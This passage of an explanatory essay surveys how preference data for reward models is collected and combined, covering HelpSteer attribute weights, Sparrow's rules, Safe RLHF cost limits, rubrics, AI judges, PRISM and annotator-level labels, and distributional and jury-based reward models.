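The reply depends partly on whose preferences are averaged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors does not optimise society's preferences. In the Pell Grant example, giving every label equal weight does little for low-income students if few of them give feedback. Even with a representative sample, the trained model doesn't give people an average in the ordinary sense, because with a typical β, it will nearly always give the majority's answer when labels split 60/40 between two incompatible answers.

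Whether that is fair also depends on whether the same people keep losing. People who are in the majority on some questions and the minority on others get their way fairly often, but people who are in the 40% on every question about religion or family life lose nearly every time. A reward model that never receives annotators' identities can't distinguish these situations, and neither can a developer who has kept only the majority labels. Padmakumar and colleagues' work improves predictions of what most people prefer, but they acknowledge that it leaves open how to treat minority views fairly.

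When a prompt is unclear, an assistant's default can also be to ask what the user meant or to cover several interpretations. Current evaluation methods may discourage asking. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, an AI judge scored responses that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and responses that asked for clarification 6.9. But covering several interpretations makes answers longer, and length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets.

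Defaults matter less when users can easily override them. Someone who finds an answer too long can ask for a shorter one and will probably get one that suits them. But a user who gets a refusal usually can't get around it by asking politely, and one who never hears about a grant won't know to ask about it.

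## Labelling separate qualities and writing down the criteria

Several teams have asked annotators to judge one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict. The developers must then combine the answers themselves, so they have to write down a value for the weight w from the earlier example.

### Rating five attributes

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use multi-attribute labels, which are separate ratings of a response on several named qualities. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 annotators in the United States rate each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

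- **Helpfulness** is the overall usefulness of the response.
- **Correctness** means including all the relevant facts without errors.
- **Coherence** means consistency and clarity.
- **Complexity** is the level of expertise that someone would need to write the response.
- **Verbosity** is the amount of detail.

The researchers wanted to stop reward models from giving answers higher quality scores just because they are longer. Training a reward model to predict verbosity separately should make this less likely.

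Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept the five attributes but had several people rate each response. They trained a reward model with five outputs, one for each attribute, to match the annotators' ratings as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so they combined three of the outputs:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

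The researchers, not the annotators, chose these weights, picking the combination that best separated preferred from rejected responses in the RewardBench test. Fitting weights to a benchmark adopts the judgements of its creators, even though it looks like a technical step. For example, RewardBench includes a safety section that favours refusals of unsafe requests, so its creators had already decided which requests count as unsafe.

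The weights are also a poor guide to how much each attribute affects the score in practice. Correctness ratings had a standard deviation of 1.27, and coherence ratings had 0.65 because nearly all the responses were coherent. A typical difference in correctness therefore changes the score by about 1.02 points (0.8 × 1.27), and a typical difference in coherence by only 0.29.

The same project also tried a method that needs no weighted sum. The team trained a language model to write responses with whatever ratings the prompt requested, then requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity. They chose 2 for the last two qualities because it gave better responses than 4. In principle, a user who wanted an expert's answer could request different ratings, which a single reward score would not allow.

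### Marking errors where they occur

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the faults in answers to factual questions. Annotators highlighted passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and passages with incorrect or unverifiable facts. They also noted any important information the answer left out. So that the categories would not overlap, annotators were told not to check the facts in a passage they had already marked as irrelevant.

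The researchers trained a reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model scores every clause, the accuracy model scores every sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. The total reward is a weighted sum of these scores, for which the researchers chose weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. They then varied the weight on relevance and kept the others fixed. The table shows how the reward models scored the resulting answers.

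| Weight on relevance | Clauses without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

Lowering the weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer. The model copied more from its source documents, which made its answers more accurate and complete but less direct. A person who wants a quick answer might prefer the model in the top row, while a student might prefer the one in the bottom row. The annotators' marks cannot be used to decide which model is better, because all three were trained on the same marks.

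Some judgement also remains within each category. Wu and colleagues inspected 20 clauses on which the relevance model and the annotators disagreed, and all 20 contained background information related to the question. Deciding whether to include such information can involve values, as it did when annotators rejected unprompted remarks about sustainability.

### Judging one rule at a time

DeepMind made an early attempt to replace broad words such as "harmless" with specific rules when it trained its chatbot Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 such rules, including bans on threats, stereotypes and financial advice. An annotator saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it did. In a separate task, annotators chose the best of several responses.

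The researchers based their rules about harm on published lists of harms and consulted a company lawyer about legal, financial and medical advice. They stressed that the rules were not comprehensive. Coyne classifies the project under the evidence model because annotators report whether a rule was broken. This fits the annotators' task well, but the researchers chose the rules, and that choice is closer to the extension model.

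One reward model was trained to estimate the probability that a conversation broke a given rule. During reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the scores for all the rules, put this average and a general preference score on the same scale, and added them. Averaging gives every rule equal weight, so making a threat lowers the chatbot's reward as much as giving financial advice.

To choose between several finished responses, Sparrow used a different formula, which multiplied the rule scores together and took the 23rd root. Suppose a response has a 1% chance of complying with one rule and is certain to comply with the other 22. Its average score is 0.96, but the second formula gives 0.82, deducting about four times as much for one clear violation. How serious a single violation should be is a moral question, and the programmers' choice of average determined the answer here.

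Rules can also conflict with what people prefer. One of Sparrow's rules forbids it to claim opinions, but PRISM's participants tended to reject responses that declined to give opinions on controversial topics. Training Sparrow with rewards for preferences alone made it break the rules more often. Glaese and colleagues suggest that annotators who had never worked on the rules may have chosen responses that broke them. Annotators also disagreed about whether some conversations broke a rule, partly because some requirements were ambiguous. The final version broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it do so.

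### Setting a limit on harm

A weighted sum lets enough helpfulness compensate for any amount of harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on harm instead. Its annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

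The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, r. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, c, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The safety labels give the cost a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores normally lack: unsafe responses should score above zero and safe ones below it. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), training then has to

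maximise the average of r(response), while keeping the average of c(response) ≤ d.

The algorithm does this by maximising

average r − λ(average c − d),

and adjusting λ as it goes. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls. The trade-off between helpfulness and harm is still present, since λ does the same job as the ratio (1 − w)/w in the earlier example. But the developers now choose d, and the algorithm finds the λ that meets it.

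The limit applies to the average cost, so it permits some harmful responses. Suppose each harmless response has a cost of −2 and each harmful one has a cost of 8. If a share x of responses is harmful, the average cost is 8x − 2(1 − x) = 10x − 2, so a limit of d allows any x up to (d + 2)/10.

| Limit d | Largest share of harmful responses allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| −1 | 10% |
| −1.5 | 5% |

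A developer could not work out which row to choose from any number of preference labels. A stricter limit usually makes the model refuse more legitimate requests, and people who agree on all the facts can disagree about how many of these refusals are acceptable to avoid one harmful answer. Choosing d is therefore a value judgement. It is better than the trade-offs hidden in ordinary preference labels because the developers have to state it, and outsiders can object to it if the developers publish it.

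Publishing d alone would tell readers little, though, because the average cost depends on the prompts used in training. Adding malicious prompts tends to raise the average and make the model more cautious under the same limit. The meaning of a given cost also depends on the 14 categories and how annotators applied them.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost below zero, but settled for a limit on the average cost because the stricter version was hard to guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and develops a method with stronger assurances. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and makes the trade-off as it generates a response, which could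 let whoever runs the model set the balance. Better guarantees make a model more likely to respect the limit, but do not help anyone choose it.

Over three rounds of Safe RLHF training, the share of responses to a set of test prompts that annotators marked as harmful, by the researchers' own standard, fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The researchers also trained models with seven fixed weights between helpfulness and harm. In GPT-4's ratings, all seven balanced the two worse than the Safe RLHF model did. This is good evidence for adjusting the weight during training.

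### Whether separate labels are better

Annotators should agree more when each question concerns a single quality, because they can then agree without sharing the same priorities. Dai and colleagues found some support for this. Their annotators agreed on 69.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.5% for harmlessness, but on only 61.7% when giving one overall preference. The gain is modest. Annotators who agreed on a third of the harmlessness comparisons only by chance would produce about the same harmlessness figure, so most of the disagreement evidently does not come from weighing harm against helpfulness.

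Wu and colleagues also report higher agreement on separate kinds of error than on overall comparisons, and a clearer benefit for the reward models. Their completeness model predicted annotators' comparisons with 70.9% accuracy, while a model trained on overall preferences predicted those preferences with 57.2% accuracy. Both kinds of label took about six minutes per question to collect. When annotators compared the final language models overall, they preferred the one trained on separate errors in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on overall preferences in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. The answers were short and factual, and annotators had source documents to check them against, so the results may not apply to personal advice or politics.

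The HelpSteer2 ratings show that a narrower question does not always produce more agreement. The table gives each attribute's weighted kappa in the first batch of ratings and in the published dataset, and its correlation with helpfulness.

| Attribute | First ratings | Published dataset | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
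| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Annotators agreed less about coherence, complexity and verbosity than about overall helpfulness. The low kappa for coherence is partly a statistical effect, because kappa tends to be low when almost every response gets the same high rating. The low agreement on complexity and verbosity is harder to explain this way, and suggests that "how complex is this?" is no clearer a question than "how helpful is this?"

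Much of the improvement between the two columns came from discarding ratings that disagreed. Wang and colleagues clarified their guidelines, but they also kept only the three closest ratings of each response, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and dropped responses whose helpfulness ratings remained far apart. They left about half of the annotations out of the final dataset. They acknowledged that some of these differences could reflect genuine preferences, so the figure of 0.79 does not show that people agree about what is helpful.

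Separate ratings also did little to improve the reward model's accuracy. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one model on all five attributes, which scored 92.4% on RewardBench, and another on helpfulness alone, which scored 93.0%. They point out that using one attribute also avoids having to choose weights. The annotators then make the trade-off themselves when they rate helpfulness. However, Coyne cites *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) as evidence that labels for separate aspects outperform overall ones. Whether separate labels improve performance seems to depend on the task and on which aspects the developers choose.

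Collecting annotators' reasons did not help either. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to explain their choices in writing, and trained a model to write an explanation before choosing a response. That model scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for a similar model trained only to name the better response. The dataset was small and the explanations followed no fixed structure, so more systematic reasons might be more useful.

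### Ratings and comparisons

Multi-attribute labels usually require annotators to rate each response on its own, which gives up the supposed reliability of comparisons. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested whether comparisons are more reliable, using 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. Computer science students rated the quality of each response and, at another time, compared the same responses in pairs. Annotators agreed about as much on ratings (a kappa of 0.48) as on comparisons (0.43), so the study found no evidence that comparisons produce better data.

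However, the two methods did not always produce the same labels. An annotator's comparison matched the choice implied by their own ratings in 60% of cases and contradicted it in 12%. In the rest, one method gave a tie. Only about a quarter of the pairs that sharply divided annotators under one method also did so under the other, so ambiguity comes partly from the question annotators are asked and not just from the responses.

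Ratings and comparisons matched much better in HelpSteer2, where the difference between two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference, compared with 0.55 for the students. One likely reason is that NVIDIA's annotators compared the responses immediately after rating them and could keep their answers consistent. The researchers also averaged several people's answers, which removes some random variation. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so comparisons record some differences that a five-point scale does not.

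### Overlapping attributes and incomplete lists

Hosking and colleagues found that a general impression of a response influences judgements of particular errors, which is a serious problem for multi-attribute labels. If annotators decide that they like a response and then give it high marks for everything, five ratings contain little more information than one. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. This could be because a general impression influenced both ratings or because factual accuracy really determined how helpful the responses were, and the correlation alone does not show which.

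Verbosity ratings were almost unrelated to helpfulness ratings, so annotators didn't let their general impression of a response affect every rating. This is only mildly reassuring, because a long answer is not obviously better or worse than a short one, and a general impression is more likely to affect ratings of qualities that everyone considers good.

Whatever its cause, the overlap makes the weights hard to interpret. Helpfulness and correctness together have about three-quarters of the weight in the goodness formula, and they measure nearly the same thing. A developer who raised the weight on correctness to make a model more truthful would mostly be rewarding general approval. Labels for different qualities do not always overlap, however. *BeaverTails* (2023), which used the same kind of labels as Safe RLHF, found no significant correlation between helpfulness scores and whether a response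 was safe. An unsafe response, such as one that helps with a crime, can be very helpful to the person who asks, so annotators had an obvious reason to judge the two qualities separately.

The choice of attributes is a further value judgement. Wang and colleagues describe their list as "not exhaustive", and support their choice by showing that the other four attributes explain 73% of the variation in helpfulness. The remaining 27% could reflect error, taste or qualities that annotators were not asked about. Annotators for another dataset, Open Assistant, rated creativity and humour. The HelpSteer team left these out because they can help in a story but hinder a business task, and many HelpSteer prompts were business tasks such as summarising a document. A company building a tool for novelists might reasonably include them.

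Leaving a quality off the list can also keep a conflict between qualities out of the data. The HelpSteer2 team excluded unsafe content and did not ask for ratings of harm, so its labels are of little use for measuring how much helpfulness people would give up to avoid harm.

### Stating the criterion

Developers can also write down the standard before anyone judges a response. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attached a written criterion to every comparison in a dataset covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Their reward model scores a response using the criterion as well as the prompt. In the career example, response A could win under "prefers concise, practical advice" and response B under "wants emotional support", and the two labels would no longer contradict each other.

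Writing down the criterion helps when people disagree because they understand "better" differently, but it did not remove all disagreement. The researchers discarded 23% of their test examples because the criteria were invalid, and another 15% because annotators' preferences conflicted. The same three PhD students wrote the criteria and judged the responses, so a wider group might have disagreed more. For 69,000 of the training examples, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that would justify choosing one of the responses, and other models checked it. Such data can teach a reward model to follow a stated preference, but they are not evidence of which preferences people hold. Developers still have to choose a default for when a user doesn't state a preference.

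A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a response. In 2025 and 2026, developers also used rubrics to compute rewards. A language model checks each item, and the reward is the number of points earned. For the career prompt, a rubric might award 3 points for giving five ideas, 1 for acknowledging the user's feelings and 2 for not suggesting that the user give up a secure income. Response A earns 5 points and response B, which suggests leaving the job, earns 4. If the last item instead awarded 2 points for considering whether the job is worth keeping, A would earn 3 and B would earn 6. The rubric's criteria now include the choice between security and fulfilment on which two annotators previously disagreed.

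Publishing a rubric lets people criticise such choices, as publishing a limit on harm does. It can also make some of them look more factual than they are. For example, a grader can reliably check whether a response recommends resigning, but this doesn't show that the item belongs in the rubric.

Written criteria can also be left out of the data used to train the reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), language models annotated each preference pair in the initial pool with notes on how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities the user would want, and how an annotator should decide. People checked and edited the notes for some of the pairs, and language models used those examples to label many more. The researchers kept 26 million pairs and trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on them. The largest outperformed every other open reward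 model on seven benchmarks, so careful labelling improves a reward model's single score. However, a reward model trained only on the winning and losing responses cannot use a tag that marks a choice as controversial.

### When a model does the judging

Constitutional AI replaces the annotators with a model that applies written principles. Coyne notes that AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback and has performed about as well or better on benchmarks. Coyne also argues that because the principles in a constitution are more specific than the vague instructions in ordinary RLHF, they express more of the designers' preferences.

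The designers' control is limited because the model interprets their words based on its earlier training. Human annotators also differ in how they interpret words, but some of those differences cancel out across a group, whereas a single model judge applies the same interpretation to millions of pairs.

Using several models may not add much variety. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with one another more than human annotators did, which they consider a possible sign of bias and a lack of diversity. The models' choices were moderately correlated with people's, but the two groups agreed little about how much better the preferred response was. High agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that their labels are right. Liu and colleagues combined the judgements of several models to reduce the influence of any single model's bias. This should help with faults that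 the models don't share, but it can't correct a preference that they all learned from similar text.

An AI judge's preferences can also affect the tests meant to detect them. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with a rival on six sets of difficult questions. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on the sets where people had decided the right answers, but the rival led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those where GPT-4 had decided them. The researchers suspect the rival had this lead because its training data included judgements by GPT-4. If so, a developer who looked only at the overall score would have mistaken agreement with GPT-4 for better judgement.

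This evidence concerns judgements of quality in general and does not show which moral or political values AI judges favour. But the AI judge in the previous section favoured compliance when annotators were split over refusing a request. An advantage of AI judges is that researchers can question them repeatedly at little cost. Changing one detail of a response and asking again would reveal many of a judge's preferences, including some missing from its constitution.

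### Different annotators for different questions

Most of these projects ask the same kind of annotator about every quality. Coyne proposes a separate annotation process for each quality, with different kinds of annotators. For example, doctors might judge whether a dosage is correct, while a representative sample of the community judges whether a song lyric is offensive.

Coyne would give a representative group authority over political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a factual answer to who won but thinks the decision to refuse needs democratic input. One risk of this proposal is that the group could vote to withhold a well-established fact. Somebody also has to decide which questions are factual and which are controversial before sending them to different annotators, and people often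 disagree about that.

Running several processes costs more, and Coyne expects that adding another will eventually stop being worthwhile. Combining the results is harder. Suppose four out of five doctors call a response accurate, 30% of the community finds it offensive, and it fits the company's style perfectly. These results have no common unit. Coyne acknowledges that the proposal doesn't solve this problem, but fairly answers those who prefer overall labels that such labels also contain weights, which are hidden.

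Developers could set limits on some qualities, as Safe RLHF does, and maximise the others, but they would have to choose each limit. To set the weights, they could ask people directly. Coyne's sample instructions include asking annotators, as representatives of their community, how they would weigh helpfulness against harmfulness. Asking in general terms is a problem because the right weights depend on the case. Accuracy matters far more in an answer about medication than in a limerick. To account for this, the representatives would have to compare particular responses and decide which was better overall, and their answers would again be overall preference labels.

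## Keeping differences between annotators in the data and the reward model

Developers can also keep asking for a single overall verdict, but record who gave it or how widely people differed. A seven-to-three split then stays in the data, and developers can decide later what to do with it.

### Whose feedback counts

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to include information about the people who scored the models' answers. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who described their background, their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave. Each participant then had about six conversations with chatbots. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered, and the participant scored each answer. A pseudonymous ID links every score to the participant's profile, so researchers can recalculate any result for a different group of participants.

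The ranking of the models depends on which participants are included. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, and a small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia. Rankings also depended on the subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did well when participants raised something controversial but not when they could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these differences are due to chance, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people varied a good deal.

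The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew a group from the US sample, picked the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that served the population badly. Groups of 100 men tended to choose worse models for the whole sample than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants chose slightly better models for the whole sample than representative groups did, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred them, but their choices were worse for people who weren't white.

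In the US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared, usually alongside three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance with four models. Participants who chose another model may often have preferred its answer only slightly.

PRISM is a limited measure of public opinion. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so people in different countries were partly judging different conversations.

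### Giving annotators something to disagree about

Knowing who chose a response helps little if all the responses express similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) investigated how often this happens.

The team surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the responses to differ along a known dimension of values, such as traditional and religious versus secular and rational, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis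 left out cases where people chose the fourth response, an ordinary answer from a Llama model, so it may understate how many people are content with what models already write.

The researchers got a wider range of values by asking one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one response that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably widen the range of values.

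They then tested whether models could learn from the more varied sets. A GPT-4o judge labelled responses to PRISM's prompts according to one chosen value at a time, and the team fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. Models trained on ordinary responses expressed the chosen value better than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, while those trained on varied responses did so in roughly 70 to 90% of cases. The same judge also marked the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from such data but doesn't measure what annotators want.

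The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. However, the deliberate variety probably also produced the irrelevant remarks about sustainability that annotators rejected.

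### Releasing each annotator's labels

Dataset creators can publish a single combined label for each item, the share of annotators who chose each label, each annotator's labels, or those labels with information about the annotators. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) set out these options in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* and argue for publishing individual labels, with background information about the annotators where creators can do so responsibly.

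The share of annotators who preferred each response doesn't show whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. If ten annotators split seven to three on each of 20 pairs, the published shares are identical whether the same three people are outvoted every time or everyone is sometimes in the minority.

Prabhakaran and colleagues used eight tasks from three existing datasets to look for annotators whom the majority label represents badly. When people marked texts for disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. On a sentiment task, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement with the majority. The researchers acknowledge that some of these annotators may have guessed or misunderstood the instructions. In the sentiment data, white annotators agreed with the majority label slightly more than Black annotators did (an average kappa of 0.42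 against 0.37), while gender and politics made no significant difference. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). The case for keeping individual labels therefore rests more on differences between individuals than between groups.

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank make the same request for preference datasets, and add that the developers of major models have told the public almost nothing about their annotators since 2022. *Selbstzweck* is German for "an end in itself". They think developers should preserve legitimate disagreement even when doing so doesn't improve a model's performance.

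Cost is the most obvious objection. With a fixed budget, paying five people to judge each pair means judging a fifth as many pairs. Padmakumar and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have people label existing datasets again, so they asked a Llama model for ten judgements of each pair. If k of the ten favour one response, they calculate

m = |k − 5| / 5,

which is 1 when the judgements are unanimous, 0.4 for a seven-to-three split and 0 for an even one. They subtract m from the score gap in the Bradley–Terry loss, so training pushes the two scores further apart when the judgements agree. On prompts with several good answers, this raised the reward model's correlation with estimated public preference from 0.57 to 0.63. It made almost no difference on prompts with one correct answer. But ten samples from one model are not ten people, and Padmakumar and colleagues warn that the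 method may misrepresent users.

Protecting privacy is harder. PRISM's participants discussed abortion, religion and their relationships, and their profiles list age, ethnicity, faith and country. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with IDs, checked for personal details and forbade users of the data to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that risks remain. Removing or blurring the background information would reduce those risks, but it would most harm research on small groups, whose members are also the easiest to identify.

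### Asking annotators to state their standpoint

A profile lists an annotator's characteristics but does not show which of them, if any, affected a given judgement. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to identify these characteristics themselves. Thirty people recruited online first wrote about their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had shaped their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, highlighted the passages that mattered, linked each passage to parts of their identity and explained the connection.

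The part of a participant's identity that shaped their objection depended on the text. One Black woman objected to the job advertisement as a woman and to the skincare advertisement because of her ethnicity. Another participant first rated the job advertisement as very fair, but on reflection noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual applicants. Several wrote that they knew little about disability or the experience of ethnic minorities. A developer could use such remarks to distinguish confident objections from tentative ones.

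Fixed categories still caused problems. One participant's explanation was mainly about income and class, but she tagged it with gender. Others gave one-word answers or answers unrelated to the text. The exercise also brought back painful memories for some people and made others feel guilty about their advantages. Judging two short texts took 32 minutes on average, or about £4.80 per person at the rate the researchers paid, so companies are unlikely to do this for a million pairs. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the exercise for high-stakes or morally complex cases.

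Everyone in the study did the exercises, so the study cannot show how they would have judged the texts otherwise. Asking people to think about their gender and ethnicity before they rate something for fairness may change the rating. If so, their stated standpoint would partly be a constructed preference that the method helped create.

### Accepting more than one response

An annotator who must choose between two responses has to mark one as worse, even if they would have been happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept or reject each response separately. Their example is a question about Malaysia's independence. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" is right for the formation of Malaysia, when Sabah and Sarawak joined. A preference label would reward one answer and penalise the other.

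The study had 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts based on local online discussions about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged three responses to each prompt. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the responses were acceptable to a majority. Training that rewarded only the most widely accepted response would discard the other acceptable ones.

The 79% is about what we would expect from how often participants accepted responses overall. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If every judgement were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, at least two out of three people would accept a given response 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such responses. The result therefore doesn't show that different responses appealed to different cultural standpoints, although some of the written reasons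 suggest that they did. The three responses, which came from three language models, also sometimes took the same cautious position.

A person can accept two responses and still prefer one of them, so a forced choice isn't necessarily wrong, but it measures preference rather than acceptability. Accept-or-reject labels also depend on how lenient each participant is, a difference that cancels out in comparisons. The strictest participant accepted an average of 1.33 responses out of three, and the most lenient accepted 2.69. Chua and colleagues present the study as a diagnosis, with a sample too small to describe Malaysian opinion, and they didn't train a reward model. Whether such labels would produce a better assistant is still unknown.

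### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response. In the version that Zhang and colleagues developed in their work on diverging preferences, the spread is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The mean stands for how good people find the response overall, and s for how much they differ. Training works as follows:

1. The model reads a prompt and two responses, and predicts a mean and a variance (s²) for each response.
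2. These determine a bell curve for the difference between the two scores. Its mean is μ(A) − μ(B). Its variance is s(A)² + s(B)², less an allowance for the fact that people judge similar responses similarly.
3. Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a label. Between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and above 1.5 as a significant one, with the same cut-offs in reverse for B.
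4. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of annotators who would give that label. Training brings these shares closer to the annotators' actual labels.

Suppose two responses have equal means, and ignore the allowance for similarity. If both have an s of 0.5, the model predicts that 52% of annotators will call the pair a tie and 3% will have a significant preference for one response or the other. If both have an s of 2, it predicts 14% ties and 60% significant preferences, split evenly between the two responses. A Bradley–Terry model would give the two responses equal scores in both cases, so it could not distinguish annotators who are indifferent from annotators who disagree with each other.

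Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well models identify contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and the new model scored 0.62. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicts the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65. Neither change noticeably affected how well the models predicted which response people prefer. A score of 0.62 is high enough to help find divisive prompts in a large dataset, which is how the researchers used their models, but too low to rely on for a single pair. They left training a language model with these rewards to future work.

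The predicted spread can also be hard to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that if labels record only which response won, the model's prediction depends on

(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²).

Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so the labels fit both sets of values equally well. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs prevent such rescaling, but work only with labels that record how strong each preference is.

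Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two anchors, which are fixed levels of quality. Labels then record whether a response on its own clears the lower anchor and whether it clears the higher one. The probabilities of clearing the two anchors together determine the response's mean and standard deviation. For example, if the anchors are at −1 and 1, a response with an 84% chance of clearing the lower one and a 16% chance of clearing the higher one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

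On RewardBench, a standard test, small reward models trained on MultiPref scored 73% without anchors and between 78% and 82% with them. But the anchor labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, and the baselines were trained without this extra information. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning from stronger models. Each response also got a single machine-made verdict on each anchor, so those labels contain no disagreement between people, and the predicted spread may partly measure how hard the verdict was to predict.

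Even with a perfect estimate of the spread, developers would still have to decide how to use it. Fang and colleagues tried rewarding a low point on the curve instead of the mean. At the tenth percentile, the reward is μ − 1.28s. A divisive response with a mean of 2 and an s of 2 then gets −0.56, while a duller one with a mean of 1 and an s of 0.5 gets 0.36. Ranking by the mean would reverse the order. In their tests, using low percentiles led to responses that a separate reward model scored higher. This rule favours responses that few people dislike, much as the Borda count does. That may suit medical advice better than fiction.

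A developer could instead have the assistant ask what the user wants, or describe several views when annotators disagree widely. Xu, Santosh and Plank compare the second option to a court that issues one binding judgment and publishes the dissents. Describing several views works for a question about politics but not for a decision about whether to refuse a request, because an assistant can't both give the requested instructions and withhold them.

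### Choosing a jury

The spread of ratings shows how much annotators differ, but not who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) builds a toxicity detector that takes their identities into account. Its model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate any comment. The operator then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men divided equally between four racial groups. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings, and takes the median of the juries' average ratings. It can also show each juror's predicted rating and find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the result.

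Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for the detector. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people in the original dataset, which changed the classification of 14% of comments. The system also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard detector. These results show that the choice of jury matters and that the predictions are reasonably good, but not whether the changed classifications were improvements, since that depends on who ought to decide.

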